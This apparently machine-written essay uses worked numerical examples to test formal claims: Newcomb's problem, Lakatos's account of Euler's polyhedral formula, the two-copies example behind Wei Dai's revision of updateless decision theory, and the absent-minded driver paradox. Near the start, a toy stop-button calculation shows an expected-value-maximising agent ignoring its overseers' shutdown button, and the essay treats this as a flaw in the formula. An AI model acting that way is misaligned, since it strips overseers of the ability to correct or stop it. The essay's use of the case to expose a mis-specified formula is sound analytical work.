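# Worked numerical examples as error checks on formal alignment proposals

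## What a worked example can test, and how mathematicians respond to counterexamples

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems that do what their designers and users intend. Much of the work is experimental, but some is closer to mathematics and borrows from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. Here a researcher writes down a rule for an agent and works out how an agent following it would behave. The proposal is formal if its author states it precisely enough, as a formula, algorithm or theorem, for other people to compute its consequences. The simplest way to compute them is with a worked example, a small instance in which every quantity has a value, so anyone can calculate the result by hand and compare it with the author's claim.

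Three terms come up often. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $3. A policy specifies what an agent does for every input it might receive. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its overseers correct it, change it or shut it down.

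In a toy case, an agent can see whether its overseers have pressed a stop button, and can then carry on or stop, which gives four possible policies. Suppose that a finished task is worth 10, a stopped task is worth 0, and the overseers press the button with probability 0.1. Always carrying on has an expected value of 10. Stopping only when the button is pressed, as a corrigible agent would, has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that simply maximises expected value therefore ignores the button.

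### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the most famous small calculation in decision theory. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

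Evidential decision theory holds that an agent should condition on its choice when calculating expected value, treating the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under this theory, the agent should therefore take one box.

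Under causal decision theory, the agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, because the predictor has already acted. Let p be the probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for any value of p, so the theory recommends it.

Neither calculation contains an arithmetic error. Both sides would say that they maximise expected value, but the example shows that they use the phrase for two different formulas. The formulas mostly agree in everyday choices, so it takes an unusual case like this one to tell them apart.

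### Four ways for a proposal to fail

The arithmetic or a step in a proof may be wrong. Someone working through Newcomb's problem might forget that an agent who takes both boxes and fools the predictor also collects the extra $1,000. The expected payoff then comes to $10,990 instead of $11,000, but the advice does not change. A misplaced minus sign, like the one found in a proposed formula for corrigible AI, is more serious because it can reverse a ranking. Such errors are the easiest to expose, because a second person who redoes the calculation gets a different answer.

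An assumption may be false in the case where people apply the result. Suppose the 99% figure came from tests on other people, and the predictor is only 50% accurate for this agent. Conditioning on the choice now gives an expected $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, so the recommendation changes to taking both. The break-even accuracy is 50.05%. A worked example helps here only if someone varies the inputs, because repeating the original calculation would give the same answer.

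A formula may fail to express what its author meant. In the stop button example, the arithmetic is right and the probabilities may be right too, but the designers wanted an agent that heeds the button, and the quantity they told it to maximise gives that no weight. As *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Currie, 1979) explains, Imre Lakatos similarly held that a formal theory can be "refuted" when one of its theorems contradicts the informal mathematics it was supposed to capture. Currie cautions that the informal ideas may themselves be defective, so a contradiction does not by itself show that the formal theory is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, the question of which is at fault remains unresolved. Those who find two-boxing obvious take the $990,000 as proof that conditioning is the wrong formula, while those who find one-boxing obvious draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

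Finally, a quantity that the formula needs may be undefined, and this shows only when someone tries to put a number in. In Newcomb's problem, the 99% figure gives the conditional probabilities. An agent that had to derive them from its own beliefs would divide the probability that it takes both boxes and finds the million by the probability that it takes both boxes. If it were already certain of taking only one box, it would be dividing zero by zero.

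### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

Mathematicians have been finding faults in general statements for longer than alignment researchers have, and one of their cases has supplied a vocabulary for describing the process. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V - E + F = 2 for a solid with V vertices (corners), E edges and F faces. For a cube, 8 - 12 + 6 = 2. *The Flaw in Euler's Proof of His Polyhedral Formula* (2007) gives the theorem in its original general form, as a statement about "every solid enclosed by plane faces". Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, turned the later history of this claim into a dialogue between a teacher and pupils, with the real history in the footnotes.

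The teacher offers a three-step proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. A reader can follow the steps using a cube.

1. Imagine the cube as hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so the total is now 8 - 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining four-sided regions. Every diagonal adds one edge and one face, and the total stays put: 8 - 17 + 10 = 1.
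3. Take away the ten triangles one at a time. Removing a triangle costs either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, and neither changes the total. The last triangle gives 3 - 3 + 1 = 1.

Put the missing face back and the total is 2. Nothing in the argument seems to depend on the solid being a cube.

The pupils first object to the third step, using the cube itself as the counterexample. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flat network takes away one face but no edge or vertex, so the total becomes 8 - 17 + 9 = 0. The teacher then restricts the step to triangles on the boundary. A pupil finds an order in which the eighth removal takes away two edges and no vertex, and the total rises from 6 - 8 + 3 = 1 to 6 - 6 + 2 = 2. The proof therefore needs an argument that a suitable order of removal exists. Lakatos credits the first such argument to a paper of 1941, 130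 years after Cauchy's proof.

The cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls an example like this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof, though the conclusion may still be true. A global counterexample refutes the conclusion itself. A solid can be both, as most of those in the table are.

| Solid | V | E | F | V - E + F | Where Cauchy's proof breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
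| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Step 3, if the triangles come off in a bad order |
| Cube with a cubic cavity | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | Step 1 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Step 1 |
| Large cube with a small cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | Step 2 |
| Cube with a square hole bored through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 | Steps 1 and 2 |

The cube with a cavity has an outer and an inner surface. Removing a face from one leaves the other closed, so the whole cannot be stretched flat. The picture frame has a single surface with a tunnel through it. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) explains the difficulty using topology, the study of shapes under stretching. The frame inflates into a doughnut shape, but Cauchy's first step works only for solids that inflate into a sphere. With the small cube on top of the large one, the first step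 works but the second fails, because the large cube's upper face is a ring around the small cube. A line drawn from the ring's inner rim to its outer rim adds an edge without dividing the face in two.

The last row is a cube with a square hole through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that this solid obeys Euler's formula if its top and bottom are ring-shaped faces. The mitred frame has almost the same shape but eight more edges, which run from the outer corners to the inner ones and cut the two rings into eight trapezoids. In the bored cube, the tunnel lowers the total by 2 and each ring raises it by 1, so the two faults cancel and the formula passes if tested on this solid alone.

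### Barring monsters, barring exceptions, repairing the theorem

One of the pupils rejects the hollow cube as "a monster, a pathological case, not a counterexample", because a polyhedron is properly a surface and this is a pair of surfaces. Lakatos calls this move monster-barring. The new definition still admits two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which form a single surface with V - E + F = 6 - 11 + 8 = 3, so the pupil adds that exactly two polygons must meet at every edge. The picture frame also satisfies that condition, so he adds another to exclude it. The French mathematician E. de Jonquières made several of these arguments in earnest in 1890. Another pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V - E + F = 2, which would make the theorem true by definition and therefore empty.

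Rejecting a counterexample isn't always monster-barring, since the critic may have missed a condition that was already in the claim. A fair test is whether the claim included that condition before the counterexample was raised, which should be easy to check in a formal proposal.

*Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) distinguishes exception-barring, which accepts a counterexample and narrows the claim, from monster-barring, which denies that the object is a counterexample at all. One pupil in the dialogue restricts Euler's formula to polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure" such as the joined tetrahedra. The small cube on the large one has none of these, but V - E + F is still 3. A list of exceptions covers only those that somebody has already found. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published such a list in 1812–13, and he and his editor seem to have thought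 it complete, but it lacked the joined tetrahedra, which were discovered twenty years later. The pupil then restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. This is much safer, but it excludes too much. An L-shaped block has a dent and still satisfies the formula, since 12 - 18 + 8 = 2.

The teacher prefers lemma incorporation, which means finding the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and adding it to the theorem as a condition. The picture frame breaks the assumption that the surface will lie flat once a face is removed, so the teacher restricts the theorem to polyhedra that satisfy it and calls them "simple". The small cube on the large one breaks the assumption that a line across a face divides it, so the teacher also requires the faces to be "simply connected", which rules out ring-shaped faces. In Lakatos's account, the theorem now covers simple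 polyhedra whose faces are all simply connected, including the L-shaped block. Readers can see from the proof why each condition is there.

The repaired theorem still has a drawback, because it excludes the bored cube, for which the formula happens to hold. Currie argues that it may be better to look for a relation that also covers the awkward solids, with Euler's formula as a first approximation to it. One such relation for the solids in the table is V - E + F = 2(S - T) + R, where S is the number of separate closed surfaces, T the number of tunnels and R the number of ring-shaped faces. The hollow cube has S = 2 and T = R = 0, so V - E + F = 4. The bored cube has S = 1, T = 1 and R = 2, so V - E + F = 2.

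### The objection from history

Historians have rightly complained that events did not happen in this order. Lhuilier described the hollow cube, the frame and the stacked cubes in one memoir, soon after Cauchy's proof, whereas the pupils discover them one by one at moments that suit the argument. Lakatos, unapologetic, called his dialogue a "rational reconstruction" and joked that actual history is often a caricature of such reconstructions. One critic, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called this "philosophy fabricating examples". Lakatos's second case study, on a theorem of Cauchy's about continuous functions, is questionable for a different reason. He first presented the theorem as false and said that the mathematician Seidel had repaired it by finding the missing condition. In a later essay he argued that it had been true all along, given what Cauchy understood by the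 continuum.

Currie replies that the book has two aims, to set out rules for improving conjectures and to show that mathematicians have used them, and that the rules should be judged on their own merits. He thinks Lakatos relied too heavily on the history and too little on those merits. This seems right, at least for the vocabulary. Whether the picture frame refutes Cauchy's first step depends on the frame, not on when anyone noticed. A dialogue about polyhedra cannot show how often mathematicians improve their theorems in this way, which is a separate question.

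### One failure against many passes

"A single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten", one of the pupils says. This holds for universal claims, such as those about "every solid of this kind" or "any agent that follows this rule", because one instance that meets the conditions but lacks the promised property makes the claim false. If a claim covers infinitely many cases, no finite number of passing instances proves it, however varied they are. A single failure does not refute a claim that a rule usually works, and a claim about ten cases can be proved by checking all ten.

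Euler tested his formula on prisms, pyramids and other solids before he had a proof, and it held each time. But as a pupil in the dialogue observes, people had mostly been looking at convex polyhedra, for which the formula is true. The pupil is paraphrasing the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel, who in 1826 complained of the "miserable way of inferring from the special to the general" in the analysis of his day. Abel thought this so seldom led to paradox because analysts had worked mostly with one well-behaved class of functions. Testing a hundred more prisms would have added almost nothing to Euler's evidence, while testing a solid shaped like a picture frame would have given him a counterexample.

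Testing a claim on examples catches slips, and passing the tests shows that the claim is worth proving. The claim still needs a proof. *Euler's Polyhedron Formula* (Paulson, 2023) proves the formula for convex polyhedra, and a computer has checked every step of the proof.

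## Two copies and two buttons: the example that changed updateless decision theory

Wei Dai published the first version of updateless decision theory in 2009, and the following February he found a bug in it. The example that exposed the bug has two agents, two options and four possible outcomes.

### How UDT1 chooses

Dai set out the theory, which he later renamed UDT1, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. In it, an AI's decision algorithm is a program S, which takes as input X everything the AI remembers and perceives, and returns as output Y what the AI does. The world is a larger program that runs S at certain points. An AI that is unsure which world it is in works with a list of candidate world programs.

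On receiving an input X, UDT1 goes through four steps.

1. Take one possible output Y and suppose that S returns Y on input X.
2. Work out how each world program would then run. Every part of it that calls S with input X gets Y. So does any part that calls different code with the same behaviour as S, such as a predictor's exact simulation of the agent.
3. Calculate the expected utility of the result, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome.
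4. Do the same for every other output, and return the best one.

The agent usually can't be certain about the second step, so Dai gave it a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which assigns probabilities to the ways the worlds might run. He left open how the subroutine would work, and much of the later argument was about that question.

The theory is "updateless" because the agent keeps counting worlds that its observations seem to rule out. In counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, a predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and sees heads. Under most decision theories, it refuses, since paying gains it nothing. A UDT1 agent instead averages the outcomes for heads and tails. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays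 ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way, so the UDT1 agent pays.

When Dai explained such examples, he often described UDT1 as finding the best complete strategy and then looking up what that strategy prescribes for the current input. But he had defined it as choosing the best output for the current input alone. He had assumed that choosing outputs this way would produce the best complete strategy, because UDT1 accounts for the logical links between different instances of the agent.

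His 2009 examples could not have exposed the difference, which appears only when payoffs depend on a combination of outputs. In counterfactual mugging, only the agent's output on heads affects the payoffs. In another example, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn and gets a separate score for each prediction, so making the best prediction at each draw gives the best set of predictions.

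### The 2010 example

A powerful being called Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy what it has done. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

S(1) is the output on input 1, and S(2) is the output on input 2. To use UDT1, copy 1 needs to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2). The theory doesn't settle this, so Dai tried both answers.

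Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies then always choose the same option, so copy 1 expects $0 from either choice and gets $0.

Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Copy 1 expects $10 from either option, so it might as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A. Both get $0, and their choices contradict the supposition.

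A probability in between doesn't help. If copy 1 thinks the copies will choose differently with probability q whichever option it takes, both options are worth $10 × q, and both copies choose A by the same tie-break. Even if they could choose by tossing coins, they would choose differently only half the time and average $5 each.

### Choosing the whole mapping first

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, makes the agent choose between mappings from inputs to outputs. Before looking at its input, the agent works out the consequences of every possible mapping and picks the best one. It then looks at its input and returns the output that the mapping gives. In this example there are four possible mappings.

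| Mapping | Copy 1's output | Copy 2's output | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A | A | $0 |
| S2 | B | B | $0 |
| S3 | A | B | $10 |
| S4 | B | A | $10 |

S3 and S4 tie, and an agent that takes the first of the tied mappings picks S3. Copy 2 has the same code, so it goes through the same list in the same order and picks S3 too. Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10. Breaking ties in the same way therefore lets the copies coordinate under UDT1.1, whereas under UDT1 it made them choose the same button.

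Dai rewrote the algorithm so that it no longer depends on the failed assumption. Lemma incorporation would have meant keeping UDT1 and adding the assumption to its claims as a condition.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formal definitions of both versions. They differ in what the agent maximises:

- UDT1, on input X, picks the output Y with the highest value of Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).
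- UDT1.1 picks the mapping f with the highest value of Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

Each sum runs over the possible histories E of all the worlds. U(E) is the utility of a history, and M is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to it. In UDT1 the intuition takes one input and one output, so it has to estimate what the other copy does. In UDT1.1 it takes a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which fixes what both copies do, so the payoffs in the table follow from the rules of the game.

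This is easy with four mappings but soon becomes impossible. *UDT1.01* (2024) explains that an agent that plans for every sequence of observations faces a doubly exponential number of policies. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, five steps give 31 situations to plan for and 2^31 policies, about 2.1 billion. Ten steps give 2^1023, a number with 308 digits. No shortcut works in general, because for any policy one can invent a world that rewards that policy and punishes all others. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discusses a problem with choosing early. An agent that settles its policy before it has had much time to think must rely on its early beliefs, and the best available theory of mathematical uncertainty guarantees almost nothing about their quality.

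### Readers who solved the puzzle

Two early commenters solved Dai's example, and Dai replied that they had missed the point. The problem isn't hard, and he had given a solution himself. He wanted to know whether an agent could find the answer through "consideration of logical correlation alone", as he had expected UDT1 to do. One reader did not know what that meant, or why anyone would want it: "Surely one just wants to make the right decisions."

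Dai wanted the right decisions too, which is why he adopted UDT1.1. But the example tested UDT1 as written, and a person who solves it has probably not followed that procedure. Someone who thinks "number 1 should take A and number 2 should take B" has chosen a mapping, which UDT1 does not say to do. People can easily add this step without noticing, as Dai had been doing himself. In 2024 a commenter on *UDT1.01* still believed that updateless decision theory computed the best overall policy by definition, and Dai had to explain that the original post included no such step.

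### An agent that passes

McAllister made a more serious objection, arguing that UDT1 could handle the example without repair. Dai had left the mathematical intuition unspecified, so McAllister filled it in. In his version, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 therefore expects $10 from A and $0 from B, while copy 2 expects $0 from A and $10 from B. Copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so both beliefs turn out to be true.

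Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, called this cheating, because McAllister had picked the beliefs that produce the answer he wanted. Nesov added, correctly, that the same freedom would let him "prove" that an agent makes the worst possible choice. If each copy is certain that the other will choose B, both choose A and get nothing.

McAllister then looked for conditions that would single out the right beliefs without assuming the answer. He proposed three:

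- The intuition is certain about what would follow from each option.
- The agent gets the payoff it expects.
- The agent's forecast for the option it rejects is also correct. If someone forced that option on it and left the other copy alone, the forecast would come true.

There are 16 ways to fill in an intuition that is always certain. McAllister checked them and found that only two meet the other conditions. Both win, one by having the copies press A and B, and the other by having them press B and A.

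This is a better argument, but it depends on the game. In this example, the conditions require the copies' choices to form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone, and every equilibrium the conditions allow pays the maximum. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a game where this fails. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose that on each side of the coin the agent is certain it would take $10 on the other side. Taking $10 is then its best option. It gets the $10 it expects, and it is right that switching to $20 on one side alone would get it nothing. All three conditions hold, yet the agent could have had $20. Any confidence above two-thirds also makes $10 the better choice, since the options have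 equal expected value at two-thirds ($10 × 2/3 = $20 × 1/3). UDT1.1 compares the four mappings from coin result to choice, which pay $10, $20, $0 and $0, and chooses the one that pays $20.

McAllister himself had doubted that his conditions would work in general. He showed that some UDT1 agents pass Dai's test, but that doesn't justify Dai's assumption that choosing outputs one at a time would reliably produce the best strategy.

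Nesov also disagreed with Dai, for a different reason. He thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry, because the inputs "1" and "2" are different and a good mathematical intuition might find a slight reason to treat them differently. Dai could see nothing in UDT1 that would do this. The disagreement can't be settled by calculation, because the formula needs a quantity, M, that has no definition.

### Obeying the experimenter

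Dai's example has two equally good mappings, but removing the tie between them helps UDT1 on only one of Dai's two suppositions. The discussion under a later post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, includes several games that test whether better tie-breaking would be enough. The simplest change is to make one of the good outcomes better, so that A for copy 1 and B for copy 2 pays $12 each, while the reverse still pays $10. If the copies expect to differ, copy 1 now prefers A and copy 2 prefers B, so UDT1 succeeds. If they expect to match, both options are still worth $0, so UDT1 can still fail.

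The next two games put Alice and Bob in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. In the first, each gets $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both run UDT1 and receive the same input, so they both press whichever button S returns. UDT1 compares $100 with $200 and presses button 2.

In the second game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each player gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The table gives the payoffs for each mapping. The averages assume that the experimenter tosses a fair coin separately for each instruction, so the players get different instructions half the time.

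| Mapping | Both told 1 | Both told 2 | Told different buttons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Always press 1 | $500 | $0 | $100 | $175 |
| Always press 2 | $0 | $500 | $100 | $175 |
| Always disobey | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

UDT1.1 picks obedience, which has a higher payoff than any other policy. UDT1 gets stuck, at least in a strict version where the agent acts only on what it can prove. If the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1, she looks for a proof that the payoff is $500 if everyone with that instruction obeys it. She has no easy way to prove this, because the experimenter may have told Bob to press button 2, and then the payoff also depends on what S returns for a different input.

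One commenter objected that obeying is simply better, unless a player thinks that its own obedience makes the other's less likely. Obeying is at least as good even then. Let r be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice does, and s the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Obeying is worth $500 × r + $100 × (1 - r), which is $100 + $400 × r, and disobeying is worth $100 × s. The two are equal only if r = 0 and s = 1, and otherwise obeying is worth more. A UDT1 agent that works with probabilities would therefore obey in all but that extreme case. The reply was that only the proof-based version shows what the theories do, rather than what people hope a mathematical intuition would do. That is reasonable, but it means that this game separates UDT1 from UDT1.1 only for agents that rely on proofs.

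For agents that use probabilities, the wiki's coin game is better evidence. It has the same structure as the $100 and $200 game, with payoffs a tenth as large, except that the two instances of the agent see different sides of the coin. UDT1 takes the larger amount when the inputs are the same but may take the smaller one when they differ. Each game has a single best mapping, so the failure comes from the differing inputs and not from a tie between mappings.

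The person who posed the button games was surprised that two later proposals, anthropic decision theory and functional decision theory, had gone back to UDT1's way of choosing.

### Different code and different preferences

Dai offered his repair only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. A small change to his example shows why the source code must be the same. Suppose copy 2's program lists S4 before S3 but is otherwise identical. Copy 1 picks S3 and returns A. Copy 2 picks S4 and, given input 2, also returns A. Both get nothing, although they want the same thing and each has picked an optimal mapping.

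*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* suggests that players who share a utility function can each adopt UDT unilaterally, because if they all use it, they are in an equilibrium with the highest possible expected utility. A commenter replied that this gives each player a reason to assume the others use UDT, but doesn't remove the need for that assumption. If the others have already settled on something else, a player may do better by going along with them. The poster agreed and said they were very unsure about the whole idea.

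The problem is harder still when the agents have different preferences. In a game that Dai posed later, two agents each choose C or D. If they choose alike, both get 0. If they differ, the one that chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Each agent does best when it alone chooses D, but if both try for that outcome, both choose D and get 0. Dai saw no principled way to decide between the two good outcomes.

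He had expected this kind of trouble when he announced the repair. He reasoned that if logical correlation can't coordinate two copies that want the same thing, it may never be enough to produce a "good and fair" outcome among agents that want different things. He suggested that designers might have to specify a fair way to merge preferences and then work out how to get agents to accept it. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* still lists game theory among the areas to which updateless decision theory "has failed to generalize".

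## The absent-minded driver: a paradox that careful calculation removes

Dai's two buttons exposed a real fault in UDT1, and an older puzzle from economics seemed to expose one in expected value. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home along a road with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

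An agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew. Game theorists had mostly neglected such cases, which now have practical uses. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it learned about everyone it rejects.

### The plan and the regret

The driver can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he won't know which is which. He can only choose a probability p of continuing and use it at every exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 - p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the trip is worth

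4p(1 - p) + p² = 4p - 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best choice is to continue with probability p = 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit and wonders which one it is. In 300 trips under this plan, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so he gives the first a probability of 3/5. He then reconsiders p. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p - 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 - p) + p = 4 - 3p. Weighting the two gives

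0.6(4p - 3p²) + 0.4(4 - 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p².

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, while the original plan gives 1.6. The driver seems to regret his plan even though he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit.

If the driver acted on his regret and continued with probability p = 1/3, he would earn less, only 1 per trip. He would also regret the new plan, because he would reach the second exit less often. The probability that he is at the first exit would rise to 3/4, and the best p would become 1/2. The only plan he would not want to change on reconsidering it is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 per trip.

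The review goes wrong because it treats the two exits differently. If the driver is at the first exit, the new p applies at both exits. If he is at the second, the new p applies only there, because he has already passed the first using the old value of 2/3, which was also used to calculate the belief of 3/5.

### Changing one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argued that a decision at one exit changes only the action at that exit. Suppose the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does now. If he is at the first exit, continuing takes him to the second, where he can expect 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, so his choice of p is worth 2p. If he is at the second, it is worth 4 - 3p, as before. The total is

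0.6 × 2p + 0.4(4 - 3p) = 1.2p + 1.6 - 1.2p = 1.6.

Every p gives 1.6, so he has no reason to leave the plan, but this alone doesn't explain why he should choose 2/3 over any other number. Yudkowsky (2016) works out in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* that the tie occurs only if the driver expects to use 2/3 at the other exit. If he expects to use a lower probability there, he should continue here with certainty, and if he expects to use a higher one, he should exit with certainty. So 2/3 is the only probability he can plan to use at both exits without having a reason to change it when he reaches one.

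Aumann, Hart and Perry (1996) called the paradoxical analysis "unsound" in the abstract of an early version, but had changed this to "questionable" by the December revision. The softer word is fairer, because Piccione and Rubinstein had done the same calculation near the end of their paper. They found that exiting and continuing were both worth 8/5, and thanked Aumann for his help with that part. They had also written that committing to the original plan was "obviously the normative rule of behavior", so they were not recommending 4/9.

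The same plan is still worth 4/3 at the bar, averaged over trips, and 1.6 at an exit, averaged over visits to exits. Three trips include, on average, three visits to the first exit, each worth 4/3, and two to the second, each worth 2. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show the same effect in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, with a passenger who makes no driving decisions. The car continues with probability 1/2 at each exit, and a $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the passenger puts the chance at 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average. Both valuations are right, and buying a ticket at every exit makes an average of $5 per trip because the passenger buys two tickets whenever the car gets past the first exit.

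### What Piccione and Rubinstein replied

The journal published the paper with several responses, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accepted that holding the choice at the other exit fixed removes the conflict, but saw no reason to treat this as the only legitimate reading. Aumann and his co-authors had said that controlling the choice at the other exit would take a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what psychic process convinces a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

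They also thought the paradox was strongest when the driver can't randomise, and here their case is good. His best plan is then to continue at both exits, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit under this plan, he is equally likely to be at either one. Assuming he continues at the other exit, he expects 1 from continuing at this one and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 from exiting. If he plans to exit instead, he must be at the first exit, and continuing just this once would get him 4. Under either plan he does better by deviating, so the method of Aumann and his co-authors gives no answer. Exiting at only one of the two places, picked at random, would average 2. But a driver who reasons the same way at both exits can't do that, and if he decides to exit he gets 0.

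A driver who treats his action at the other exit as fixed can also keep a bad plan. Suppose the payoff is 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for driving past both. A driver who plans always to exit knows that he is at the first exit. If he continued, he would expect to take the second exit and get 0, so he keeps his plan and gets 1, although always continuing would give him 2. Aumann and his co-authors accepted that the driver can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage.

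In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa proposed modelling the driver as two agents, each of whom decides at most once and either of whom may be called first. The driver's best plan is an equilibrium of this game. But Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no single absent-minded driver can achieve.

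Aumann and his co-authors asked for an explicit scenario that displays the paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein compared this to asking for an explicit barber who shaves exactly those who don't shave themselves, but they offered a variant. At each exit, a program tells the driver to continue with probability 2/3. He can type Y to accept, or N to switch to a program that uses a different probability, say 1/3, from then on. Assuming he typed Y at any exit he has already passed, N is worth 1.8 and Y is worth 1.6. These are the same figures that led to the regret, but here they are correct because N changes this exit and any later one but not an earlier one.

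The N key also changes the problem, however. The replacement program stays installed, so it gives the driver a kind of memory. Typing N at the first exit is worth 1. At the second exit, N is worth 3 and Y is worth 2. If he types Y with probability y each time, the trip is worth

(1 - y) × 1 + y × 2/3 × (2y + 3(1 - y)) = 1 + y - (2/3)y².

This is highest at y = 3/4, where it reaches 1.375, compared with 4/3 for always typing Y. Under this plan both keys are worth about 1.67 at an exit, so the regret disappears again. The variant therefore shows that always typing Y is a bad plan, at least for a driver who can randomise his answer, rather than that good plans lead to regret.

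### The argument on LessWrong

Dai introduced the problem to LessWrong in 2009 with the post *The absent minded driver*. He asked why professional decision theorists had built such an elaborate argument when the driver could recompute the best plan at each exit and follow it. Under updateless decision theory, the driver does this without needing the probability of being at the first exit.

Dai's solution gives the agent a random string at each exit and has it exit on a third of all possible strings. This means choosing a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does but UDT1 doesn't. The absent-minded driver problem could therefore have exposed the fault in UDT1 that Dai found the following February.

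One reader tried to repair the regretful calculation by letting the belief change with p. The probability of being at the first exit is then 1/(1 + p), and the expected payoff is (8p - 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The reader saw that this was wrong too, because it counts a trip twice if the driver reaches both exits. The formula gives the average payoff per exit visited, but the driver wants to maximize the average payoff per trip.

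Another reader described a solution by the economist Uzi Segal, who treats continuing from the first exit as a return to the same situation. Let V be the value of being at an exit. With p = 2/3, the probability that the driver is at the first exit and continues is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and in that case his value is again V. The probability that he is at the second exit is also 0.4, and being there is worth 2, which contributes 0.8. So V = 0.4V + 0.8, which gives V = 4/3. The same method gives V = 4p - 3p² for any p, so the value at an exit always matches the value at the bar.

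These calculations differ in which quantities they hold fixed. Before comparing options, it helps to list which quantities the choice changes and which stay fixed.

| Calculation | Probability of being at the first exit | p at this exit | p at the other exit | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning at the bar | Not needed | Varies | Varies | 2/3 |
| Reviewing the whole plan at an exit | Fixed at 3/5 | Varies | Varies only if still ahead | 1/3 |
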